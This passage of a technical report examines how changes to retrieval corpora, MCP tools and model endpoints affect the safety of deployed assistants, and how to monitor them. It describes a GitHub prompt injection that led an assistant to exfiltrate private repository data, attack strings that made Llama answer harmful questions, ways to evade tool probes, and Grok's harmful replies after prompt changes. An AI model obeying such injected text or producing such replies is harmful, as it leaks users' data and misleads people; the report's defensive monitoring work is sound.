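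These results are evidence against length as a cause. Replies were safer in the random condition, which usually had three articles, than in the answer-bearing condition, which had one. But each article was at most about 12,000 characters long, so the experiment can't rule out an effect in much longer contexts or in long conversations. The models were also told to use only the documents. If a model is given articles about birds and asked about explosives, the easiest correct reply is that the documents don't cover the question. Irrelevant documents therefore can't be relied on to make answers safer when the system prompt lets the model add its own knowledge.

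With the right document, all five models answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly, compared with less than 10% without one. They could use documents well, so their good results with harmful questions don't come from the kind of incompetence that made Gemma-7B look safe.

### Why the studies disagree

In the experiment by An and colleagues, safe documents increased unsafe answers for nine of eleven models, though the increase for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 0.4 points. In RAG-Safety-Bench, on-topic documents clearly increased unsafe answers for one model in five. Differences between models can't fully explain why the results differ, because safe documents made Llama-3-8B much less safe but did not do so for its close successor, Llama-3.1-8B.

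One likely reason is that the two teams defined harmless documents differently. An and colleagues counted a paragraph as unsafe only if both checking models agreed that it was. Indira Saravanan and Fraser checked whether the documents contained the answer. A text about police GPS trackers would pass the first check even if it contained all the information a fugitive wanted. Some of the "safe" documents in the earlier study probably contained the answer by the later study's definition.

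The requests also differed. RAG-Safety-Bench contains only questions with a specific answer, whereas the earlier study included requests to write harmful content. In one case, a model used a document on countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting that denial. A request like that has no specific answer to find in a document, and almost any related material can help the model fulfill it.

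The studies most strongly support the first mechanism, the supply of answers. Recall also occurs, at least in Qwen, and a deployer can find out only by testing whether its own model is prone to it. It is still unknown whether the changed task matters by itself, because all three studies changed the instructions along with the documents. So a clean corpus is worth having, but it doesn't guarantee safe answers.

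### How a corpus changes after acceptance

An experiment compares fixed sets of documents, while a deployed system moves from one set to another as its corpus changes. GPT-4o's figures show how much this could matter. In the experiment by An and colleagues, 5.3% of harmful questions retrieved an unsafe document. Suppose that new uploads raised this share to 20% and the rates for each situation stayed the same:

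0.947 × 11.4% + 0.053 × 38.3% = 12.8%

0.80 × 11.4% + 0.20 × 38.3% = 16.8%

The measured rates of 11.4% and 38.3% replace the invented 5% and 40% from the earlier example. The increase is smaller because GPT-4o was already less safe with harmless documents than in the example.

Uploading a document is the most obvious way to bring a harmful passage into the model's context, but deleting one can do it too. Suppose the assistant's search passes on the five best matches, and the security audit has always ranked seventh for questions about the alarm. If a colleague deletes two outdated manuals that ranked above it, the audit moves up to fifth and enters the context, although nobody has added or edited anything. A deployer who reviewed only new uploads would not find the cause.

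*Re-indexing*, in which the search component processes the whole corpus again, can have a similar effect. If the old index split the audit in the middle of the instructions, the assistant may have received only half of them. A new index with longer passages would keep them together. Replacing the *retriever*, the program that ranks passages, can also bring up text that the old one missed. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that a poor retriever can make a system look safe because it never finds the harmful document. An upgrade that makes the assistant more useful might therefore make it less safe. The better queries in the experiment by Yu and colleagues did not have this effect, but they were tested with only one small model and Wikipedia.

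Most of these changes leave distinct signs in the traces:

| Change | Sign in the traces |
|---|---|
| New document | Unknown file hash |
| Edited document or web page | Known name or address, new content hash |
| New way of splitting files | Known file hashes, new passage hashes |
| New retriever | Known hashes, different scores for the same query |
| Deletion of competing documents | Known hashes and scores, higher rank |

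Whether an attack works also depends on the corpus. An and colleagues used an automated method to find strings that made Llama-3-8B answer harmful questions when added to them. Most strings that worked without retrieval failed with it. Strings developed for five particular documents worked better, but lost some of their effect because adding them to the question changed what the search returned. A deployer can't assume that an attack that fails with the current corpus will still fail after the corpus changes. An and colleagues call for safety methods designed for changing corpora such as news.

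### Planted falsehoods

The company controls its document store, but the assistant also fetches web pages, which anyone can publish. In December 2025, the English-language site AmigoNews.net published an article falsely claiming that eight million people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. According to Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, employees of Chinese state media run the site as part of a network of 13 fake news sites. Lin and Blachez (2026) found that Microsoft's chatbot Copilot repeated the claim and cited the article, as reported in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*. Their employer, NewsGuard, rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims.

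Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes similar results with Russian disinformation, where several chatbots repeated invented corruption stories as fact and cited propaganda sites. A false page can also add false claims to the answer to a different question. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities. One of Google's Gemini models correctly replied that there were no such reports, then made false claims about King Charles and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

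Planted pages are most effective where reliable ones are scarce. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. The same probably applies inside a company. If only one document covers an unusual machine, no other document will contradict an error in it.

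### Audits of chatbots with web search

The three experiments on retrieval leave out the models that people now use most. They included only three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all several generations old. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. The 2026 audits of current chatbots with live search measure how often the chatbots repeat false claims about the news. Repeating such claims is a failure of output safety for any deployer whose policy forbids them, but the audits provide little evidence about whether chatbots give dangerous instructions.

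NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, in mid-July 2026. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted muddled answers as failures, including some that gave the false story first and useful doubts at the end.

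State-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. The bad sources may have caused the failures. Or some stories may have had little reliable coverage, which would make them harder to debunk and also leave mainly state-aligned pages to cite. NPR's comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

NewsGuard has repeated a similar audit for several years. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025, and its *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives figures for July 2025 and the combined failure rate for June. The table below combines these results with NewsGuard's June count of false claims. The last column and June's share without an answer were calculated by subtraction.

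| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard attributes the year's rise in false answers to web search. In 2024, chatbots often declined to discuss recent events or gave the date their training data ended. With search, they answered everything, sometimes from unreliable pages. By the same figures, chatbots also debunked more claims in 2025 than in 2024. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. Part of the overall increase therefore came from answering questions that chatbots would previously have declined.

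The comparison can't isolate the effect of search, because the models, their refusal rules and the claims in the audit all changed during the year. The results also varied by chatbot, with Gemini's rate of false answers rising from 7% to 17% while Claude's stayed the same, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The overall rate rose 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as the 17-point rise over the whole year. Each edition tests 10 new false claims, so harder claims can raise the rate even if the chatbots haven't got worse. NewsGuard attributed June's high figure to a surge of breaking news, including the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran.

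The latest edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covers 11 chatbots in May 2026, but NewsGuard releases the results only to registered readers. For January, NewsGuard gave a rate of more than 28%. These figures don't estimate how often ordinary users receive false answers, because NewsGuard tests every claim with three kinds of prompt, one of which imitates a person who wants to create disinformation. Few deployers will find that a third of their users want to do this, although NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* presents the mix as a reflection of real user behaviour.

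Lin and Blachez made a cleaner comparison by putting the same 10 pro-China false claims to the same 11 chatbots in English and in Mandarin, which changed the sources a search was likely to find. With neutral and leading questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The Mandarin answers cited the Chinese-language sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times, and the English answers never cited Sputnik. Meta AI's rate rose from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English.

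Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources and systems that chatbots rely on in each language. Retrieval is probably a large part of this, but training data also differ between languages. They mention a study in *Nature* which found that, in one widely used training dataset, almost a quarter of the material on Chinese leaders and institutions contained phrasing from state-coordinated media. A chatbot might therefore repeat a Chinese government position in Mandarin without searching. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), on an audit of six commercial chatbots, also describes large regional differences in accuracy and reliance on separate information ecosystems.

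Publishing an audit can change later results. After NPR shared failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. If NPR repeated the same questions, the results would partly reflect these corrections. A deployer that reports test questions to its model provider should keep others private for the next test.

### What to monitor in retrieval

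The experiments suggest that a deployer should first measure how often harmful requests retrieve a document that contains the answer. This requires checking the request and the passages together, because a document can be safe on its own, as the text about GPS trackers is until someone asks how to evade the police. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a model read both and answer "yes", "partial" or "no" to whether the documents contained the information needed for a direct answer. A deployer can run the same check on a sample of recorded requests, using the passages that entered the context. It should keep the result separate from the guardrail's verdict, since retrieved text can also cause guardrail errors.

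*Novelty* measures how much the documents in use differ from those in the acceptance tests. It can be calculated as the share of passages entering the context whose content hash is missing from the baseline. If 20,000 requests a day each receive five passages, and 4,000 of those 100,000 passages have new hashes, novelty is 4%. Only text that reaches the model counts, so an archive that is never retrieved has no effect. Re-indexing with a new way of splitting files changes almost every passage hash, so the deployer should compare file hashes instead until it has recorded a new baseline. High novelty means that the acceptance tests no longer cover much of the text the model receives, though its answers may still be safe.

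The deployer should also calculate the unsafe-output rate for each source. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 harmful requests to the company assistant:

| Context | Requests | Unsafe answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a passage from the audit archive | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Without one | 940 | 47 | 5% |
| Total | 1,000 | 71 | 7.1% |

If the 60 requests had produced unsafe answers at the same 5% rate as the others, there would have been 3 unsafe answers instead of 24. The archive would then account for 21 of the 71 unsafe answers, and removing it would lower the overall rate from 7.1% to 5.0%. This estimate assumes that the two groups of requests are otherwise alike, but they may not be, because questions about disabling alarms lead the system to retrieve security audits more often than requests for insulting jokes do. Comparing requests of the same kind reduces this problem, as does replaying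 requests without the archive.

Sources need to be grouped in useful ways. Stored documents could be grouped by folder, uploader's department and time since upload, and web pages by domain and the date when the assistant first fetched them. NPR compared the links in chatbots' answers with several public databases of state-controlled and state-aligned media, and a deployer can do the same with fetched pages. Citations aren't a reliable substitute for the retrieval record. NPR mentions research at Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries had no support in the cited sources. Since one answer can draw on several sources, the counts for each source will add up to more than the total number of answers counted.

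Refusals can give early warning of unsafe outputs if the deployer records the reason for them. A model may refuse because a request is harmful or because the documents don't contain the answer. In RAG-Safety-Bench, refusals for lack of information generally became more common with on-topic documents and more common still with random ones. A model that refuses for lack of information may answer as soon as someone uploads the missing document. If most of the company assistant's refusals of harmful requests are of this kind, its low unsafe-output rate depends on what is missing from the store. A language model can sort refusals by reason, and in RAG-Safety-Bench it agreed with human readers about 85% of the time.

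A deployer can also look for dangerous documents before any employee finds them. Each night, and after every re-indexing, a program can run a fixed list of harmful questions through the search component alone and report any newly retrieved passage that contains an answer. The test takes little compute because the main model doesn't have to respond. It could have found the security audit on the night after the upload, several days before the employee asked about the alarm.

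## How changes in tools reach the output

If the help-desk vendor alters the ticket tool, the change can reach the assistant's answers through the tool's description or its results. A nightly search that can find a dangerous new file in the document store won't detect this change.

### Descriptions and results

The model relies on the tool descriptions in its context to decide whether to call a tool and with which arguments. The Model Context Protocol doesn't check what these descriptions contain, as Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to systems that use the protocol. A new sentence in a description can therefore change the model's behaviour even if the tool's code stays the same. It can also affect requests that never lead to a call, because the model reads the whole list of tools for each request.

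The model treats a tool's result as information. If the ticket tool reports that a technician has already switched off the server-room alarm, the assistant will probably repeat this, whether or not it is true. Shen and colleagues add that a model can't reliably distinguish data in a result from commands, so a command in a result can redirect the model to a different task.

One update can affect the output by both routes. Suppose the vendor extends the ticket tool to return technicians' notes from closed tickets, and mentions this in the tool's description. The assistant now calls the tool for questions it used to answer from the document store, and some of the notes explain how to silence an alarm.

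*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a few words added to a tool's description made an agent's answer worse, although the tool still worked. The agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai, using a search tool that accepted the departure station's name or code. In a later version, the description of that parameter also said that another tool could look up the codes. The agent then looked up codes first and searched only for trains between two stations instead of between the two cities. Its score fell from perfect to 5 out of 10.

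### What version pins and hashes can reveal

A *version pin* is a setting that makes an application install one fixed version of a tool's software instead of the latest. A *definition hash* is a content hash of the tool's name, description and parameters. Deployers use both to guard against unannounced changes, but each covers only part of what can change.

| What changes | Example for the ticket tool | Version pin | Definition hash |
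|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The vendor rewrites the advice on when to use the tool | Prevents it only if the company installs the tool itself | Reveals it |
| Code | A new release also returns closed tickets | Prevents most changes if the company installs the tool itself | Misses it if the definition stays the same |
| Data behind the service | A technician adds notes to a ticket | No effect | Misses it |
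| Endpoint | The vendor moves the service to another host | No effect | Misses it if the new host offers the same definition |

Pinning a tool's version can't fix the code of a remote tool, because whoever runs the server decides which code it runs. Even with installed software, some of the code may still change after the version is pinned. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pinned the versions of 16 published MCP servers, recorded the responses of 59 tools, and repeated the requests eleven times over eleven weeks. The responses of seven tools changed by more than their normal variation, although every recorded server version stayed the same.

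Three of the seven were weather tools, which returned updated weather data. Another three could be installed with any release of a validation library across two major versions, and reinstalling them brought in a different release that changed their error messages. The seventh tool recommended pages from Amazon's cloud documentation. On a scale from 0 (same responses) to 1 (completely different), its responses had changed by 0.10 after one day and by 1.00 after 55 days. Chen and colleagues traced this change to the service behind the tool but did not find the exact cause.

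None of these changes is evidence of an attack, and a weather tool's answers should change over eleven weeks. The sample was small and favoured reputable publishers, so 7 in 59 is not an estimate for tools in general. The result still shows that an unchanged version number is poor evidence that a tool behaves as it did before.

A hash of the tool definitions can change just because a server lists the same tools in a different order. Sorting the tools by name before hashing avoids these false alarms. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) released a revision on July 28 under which servers return their tools in a fixed order. The revision also lets applications keep a copy of the list for a stated time and subscribe to notices of changes. A deployer shouldn't rely on these features yet, because many servers still support only the older protocol. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After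 the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted 1,000 randomly chosen endpoints from the official MCP registry, a public directory of servers. In November, they could determine the supported protocol generation for 549 of them, and 400 of those responded only to the older one.

The deployer should hash the tool list the model received, since the application may still be using an old copy. A separate monitoring program may see a different list, because under the new revision a server can offer different tools depending on the abilities the application declares.

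### How often tools change

The largest count is in *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026), which covers every entry in the official registry in August 2026. Of the 21,643 servers, 8,900 had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or endpoints between versions, and 40.6% had made at least one silent change, in which the meaning or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. In 370 cases (4.2%), the endpoint had moved to a different host under the same registered name. Kraishan considers most of these moves routine, but neither the registry nor the application can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

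Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and 36.4% of the 8,900 servers had one. That figure is less alarming than it sounds because these descriptions are short texts, limited to 100 characters, for people browsing the registry. The registry doesn't store the definitions that models read, so the census can't measure how often those changed.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry for 89 days up to July 28, 2026. Of the servers with enough observations, 24.8% changed their entries at least once. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, but only 3.3% of description texts did. The 24.8% is close to the result of Kraishan's census, in which 4,547 servers changed, or 21% of the whole registry. Kraishan's higher figure of 51.1% is the share among servers with several versions.

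Change was also very uneven. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, which makes a daily rate misleading. In a typical day, about 1.47% of entries changed. If each change had struck a server at random, the share changed after 30 days would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0147)³⁰ ≈ 36%

The measured share was a third of that, because the same servers changed repeatedly. New servers changed most often. In a group that Bharti could follow from the first week to the tenth, the rate fell from 20.2 to 6.9 changes per 1,000 server-days.

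Rechecking the servers with the most past changes works badly for catching changes to descriptions. Rechecking the top 5% would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and none of the new servers. Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever its description's hash changes, with a regular sweep of the whole registry as a backup. A company whose assistant has two tools can check both every day.

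Liu and colleagues compared the tools themselves, which are closer to what models read, across 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By each server's latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. That total covers each server's whole history, so it isn't a monthly or yearly rate.

Endpoints also disappear. Of the 1,000 endpoints Wang and colleagues tested, 40 were unreachable on October 24, 2026, and 119 a month later. Liu and colleagues tested servers on one hosting platform every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), 193 of 464 servers found by one internet scan were missing from another scan three days later. A missing tool is easier to notice than an altered one because calls to it fail, but the assistant may still answer the employee without the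 information the tool would have provided.

### What changed tools do to an agent's work

To measure the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 real MCP servers. In each of up to five rounds, it chose and made one of eleven kinds of change based on real version histories. They told it to preserve the tools' original functions. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with both the original and altered servers, and another model graded their work from 1 to 10.

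GPT-5.4's average score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 (13.7%) when its tools changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 7.22 to 6.18 (14.4%). Claude Opus 4.6's fell only 5.3%, so the scores of two models that start out almost equal can drop by very different amounts. Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by 0.96 points, followed by rewriting a tool's description, at 0.81. Removing a tool made little difference. The models still wrote valid tool calls, but they planned their steps and interpreted the results less well.

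A smaller test with real older versions of the tools is harder to interpret. All three leading models scored 4% to 12% lower with 50 historical versions than with the current ones. Scores therefore rose from the older versions to the newer ones, although Liu and colleagues present the result as confirmation that updates cause harm. The test shows that performance depends on the tool version, but not that real updates usually make it worse.

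*Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) tested a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, with renamed parameters, outdated examples in descriptions and irrelevant extra tools. These harmless changes also caused failures, but a program that checks the format of calls could detect most of them. Such a check would have missed the failure in the train search, where every call was valid.

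### Checking a tool by its behaviour

Because neither a pin nor a hash reveals a change in behaviour alone, a deployer has to call the tool and look at its responses. ProbeID, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, does this in five steps:

1. When the deployer accepts the tool, a program generates valid test inputs, or *probes*, from the tool's parameter list. They include extreme values, each option in a fixed list, and calls with and without optional fields. The program stores up to 512 probes with the tool's responses.
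2. Before a later use of the tool, the program secretly draws a random subset of the stored probes and sends them again.
3. It removes fields that change on every call, such as timestamps and request numbers, from both the old and the new responses. It also sorts the remaining fields and rounds decimals.
4. It compares each new response with the stored one. An exact comparison gives 0 for a match and 1 for any difference. A structural comparison gives a value in between, depending on how much of the response differs. The program then averages these distances.
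5. It refuses the tool if the average is too far above the tool's normal variation. If several tools claim to be the right one, it picks the closest match, or none if the two best are too similar.

The number of probes needed depends on how different a wrong tool is. Let γ be the *margin*, the amount by which a wrong tool's average distance from the stored responses exceeds the right tool's. With N candidates, including the right one, the closest match is correct with a probability of at least 1 − δ if the number of probes m satisfies

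m > (2 / γ²) · ln(2N / δ)

The bound assumes random probes and responses that don't depend on earlier calls. When only one tool is available, the same formula with N = 1 gives enough probes to refuse a replacement with that probability. For δ = 5%, it gives these numbers:

| Margin γ | One candidate | Nine candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 probes | 48 probes |
| 0.2 | 185 probes | 295 probes |
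| 0.1 | 738 probes | 1,178 probes |

Extra candidates add few probes because N appears inside a logarithm. Reducing the margin adds far more, since halving it quadruples the number of probes. For a tool that always gives the same response to the same input, the bound is higher than necessary, because one mismatch can reveal a change. If a change affects 30% of inputs, the probability that eight random probes all miss it is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. In a test on a live server, eight random probes were enough to distinguish the genuine tool from a copy altered in this way in 93% of trials.

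Chen and colleagues then tried the method with an agent on 16 tasks that used calculators, unit converters and scientific software. They replaced the servers with altered ones that had identical descriptions but returned some wrong values. They sent every call again to the original server with the same arguments to find out which values were wrong.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
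| Corrupted calls, out of those they could verify | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
| Tasks with corrupted inputs | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | 0 | 102 |

The check rejected nothing when the servers were unaltered. All three runs of the experiment gave the same number of affected tasks, but they used the same 16 tasks and four servers, so the benefit could be quite different with other tasks or servers.

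The benchmark's task success score was 100% in every condition, even when a medical calculator had given the agent wrong values. A safety judge that reads only the final answer could also miss these errors, because a wrong dose can look as plausible as a correct one.

The structural comparison used all stored probes and made 126,428 test calls. An exact comparison with at most 32 probes per check made 8,412 test calls and left 22 corrupted calls in 8 tasks. Exact comparison is therefore the better first choice for tools with stable responses. For tools whose values vary slightly between calls, exact comparison would raise false alarms or need a threshold so high that it could miss real changes.

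### What probing misses

All 20 remaining corrupted calls came from two tools whose probes never reached the altered behaviour. One calculated a property of a stored table of numbers, but the probes named tables that didn't exist, so the original and altered tools returned the same error. The other accepted lists of conversions, and the generator could produce only seven different probes for it, none of which included a changed conversion. More probes of the same kind would not have helped, because the margin was zero.

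Chen and colleagues also retrospectively applied an exact comparison with at most 32 probes to their eleven-week census. It would have refused only three of the seven changed tools. Three of the four it missed had only one stored probe each, too few to justify a refusal under the method's threshold.

The check can miss some changes to a tool. A tool could return correct tickets, which would match the stored responses, while copying the employee's question to an outside server. A change could also be in a field that the program removes before comparing. If someone had tampered with the tool before the deployer stored its responses, the check would accept the tampered version and refuse the genuine one. An operator who learns the probes can answer those correctly and alter all other responses, which is why the subset is secret.

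Probing would only partly work for the company assistant. Probes sent to the live ticket system could open real tickets, and the stored responses would go out of date whenever a technician closed a ticket. The company would need a test copy of the help desk with fixed tickets, and matching responses from the copy wouldn't prove that the live service ran the same code. The company can check the web-page tool only with a few fixed pages of its own, because the tool should return different text whenever a page changes.

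### From changed tools to unsafe outputs

The registry studies count changes in advertisements, Liu and colleagues measure task scores, and the ProbeID trial counts wrong values that reached an agent. None of them counts unsafe outputs. A lower task score doesn't imply a higher rate of unsafe outputs, since an agent that plans badly may also fail to carry out a harmful request.

Kraishan found that servers with silent changes had almost three times the odds of being flagged for a serious security weakness in a scan of their source code. The most common was a service open to the network without a login. But in a hand-checked sample, only 56% of the scanner's findings were real, and a weakness may never lead to a bad answer. Kraishan suspects that careless maintenance causes both the silent changes and the weaknesses. The scan found no hidden instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353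 servers, although it could have missed disguised ones.

The most direct evidence is a 2025 incident that Shen and colleagues describe. Attackers placed malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store code. When a developer's assistant read one of these files through a GitHub tool, the text led it to use a second tool to send out data from private repositories. Because the harmful text arrived as data, the attackers didn't need to alter either tool, and neither a pin nor a definition hash would have detected the attack. The incident proves that this route can cause serious harm, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often it does.

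The retrieval experiments offer indirect support, since a ticket or web page can supply a harmful answer just as a retrieved document can. The experiments covered only documents and web searches, so their rates may not apply to other tools.

A deployer can measure the effect on its own assistant by running the same harmful requests with all four combinations of old and new tool descriptions and old and new tool behaviour. If unsafe answers rise when only the description changes, the new wording is at fault, but if they rise only with the new behaviour, the tool's results are the more likely cause. The deployer needs working test copies of both versions of the tool, because a new description can lead the model to make calls for which no result was stored. The vendor of a remote service may not provide these copies.

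## How model endpoints and system prompts change without notice

The company assistant sends each finished context to an endpoint under a fixed model name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. If the provider changes what runs there, the assistant's answers can become less safe even though its documents, tools and system prompt all still match the baseline.

### What a model name leaves open

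A model's *weights* are the numbers that it learned in training. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe several ways in which a provider can alter the weights, or the way it runs them, under the same name:

| What can change | Example |
|---|---|
| Weights | The provider trains the model further to resist a new kind of attack |
| Numerical precision | The provider rounds the weights to fewer digits (*quantization*) to save money |
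| Routing | At busy hours, some requests go to a smaller model |
| Serving software and hardware | A new type of processor slightly alters the model's calculations |
| Provider's system prompt | The provider edits the instructions that it adds to every request |

The deployer's traces may not show these changes. The reported-model field reveals a substitution only if the provider fills it in accurately, and the hash of the system prompt covers only the text the deployer sent. If the provider adds instructions, the only visible sign may be a higher input token count.

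*Model equality testing* compares an endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Gao and colleagues, who developed the method, found that a third of the Llama endpoints they audited deviated from the reference weights. A deviation doesn't prove that a provider is cheating, because honest providers also make undocumented choices that alter the output, such as default system prompts and penalties for repeated words (*API-TAIL*, 2026).

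Providers announce some replacements, but a deployer can easily miss the announcements. Together AI, which hosts open models, redirects requests from an old version to an upgraded one after three days' notice, under the policy in its *Deprecations*. An upgrade can include safety tuning. The policy rules out a redirect if changes to the safety policy or system prompt noticeably affect outputs, but Together AI decides what is noticeable, and it can't know what each deployer's own policy forbids.

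xAI retired seven language-model names at noon Pacific time on May 15, 2026, and kept the names working. According to a copy of its documentation at Tech Dev Notes (2026), requests to them now go to grok-4.3, with low reasoning effort if the old model reasoned before answering and none if it didn't. An application that nobody had touched therefore switched models in the middle of a working day.

### The Grok incidents of 2025

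xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users in public on the social network X. Changes to its instructions altered those replies three times in 2025. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

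The second change came on May 14 at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, when someone at xAI bypassed the company's review process and edited the prompt to direct Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then raised claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that these replies stopped within a few hours. xAI reversed the edit and, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, promised stricter checks on prompt changes, a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that automated systems miss, and publication of Grok's system prompts.

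The third change came in July, when Grok began to post antisemitic replies and call itself "MechaHitler". In an account reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, xAI attributes this to an update of code upstream of the bot, which added a set of retired instructions at about 11 p.m. on July 7. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8 but didn't disable the bot until about 3:13 p.m., some 16 hours after the update.

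To find the cause, xAI ran *ablations*, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the three instructions that xAI blamed: not to be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, the instruction about tone led Grok to continue hate speech already in a thread when it should have refused. The harm depended on the users' posts as well as the instructions, so a test with polite posts might have missed it.

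xAI deleted the instructions and the code that had added them. It then simulated the threads that had triggered the bad replies to confirm the repair, and added monitoring and checks before release.

xAI investigated itself and did not publish the results of its ablations, so outsiders can't check how much each line contributed. Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from the history of the prompts that xAI had published since May. Working from the published text, Willison had first suspected two different lines. Publication had failed as a safeguard because staff updated the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. Internally, a hash of the final text just before each model call would have changed with the first request after the update.

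Ian Bicking, a reader of Willison's blog, objected that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into such replies, so the model must be part of the cause. xAI said the cause was independent of the underlying language model. That may be true of what changed on July 7, but how xAI had trained Grok could still have affected how severe the result was.

According to xAI, the July fault affected the bot on X but no other service that used its models. SpeechMap, a project that tests how models respond to requests for contentious speech, has measured a change in an endpoint that other companies rent. To reduce refusals, xAI changed the system prompt it adds to grok-4-fast, and it asked SpeechMap to test the model again. Its score, which rises as it refuses less, went from 77.5% to 94.1% with reasoning and from 77.9% to 97.9% without, although the model's name stayed the same. SpeechMap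 welcomed the result, but a deployer whose policy forbids partisan essays would probably have seen more violations.

### Log-probability tracking

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew attention to such changes by comparing versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks. The versions had different names, so the study did not test for silent changes. Its method also needed thousands of queries, which makes it too expensive to repeat every hour. A later project, DailyBench, ran benchmarks on five models four times a day for $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

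Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect changes to a model. Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Further training or quantization usually alters weights throughout the model, so it tends to shift these logarithms even for a prompt that has nothing to do with the change.

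The monitoring program sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output. It repeats this N times when the deployer accepts the endpoint and N times later. For each token i, it averages the log probabilities from each period, which gives aᵢ and bᵢ. The test statistic is the mean absolute difference over all k tokens:

S = (1/k) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose three tokens had averages of −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 at acceptance, and have −0.54, −1.50 and −2.96 today. Then

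S = (0.04 + 0.10 + 0.06) / 3 ≈ 0.067

That number alone can't establish a change, because log probabilities fluctuate between identical requests. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Requests may also go to different processors. The program therefore pools all 2N responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of N, and recalculates S each time. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give a value of 0.067 or more, a difference this large would rarely arise by chance, and the program reports a change.

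To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. They compared their method with model equality testing and with repeatedly asking algebra questions from a benchmark. The table reports accuracy as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test of a changed model gives a higher statistic than a test of an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

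| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The margins of error for the two most accurate methods overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking is its lower cost. Log-probability tracking was also better at detecting very small changes, down to a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less per step.

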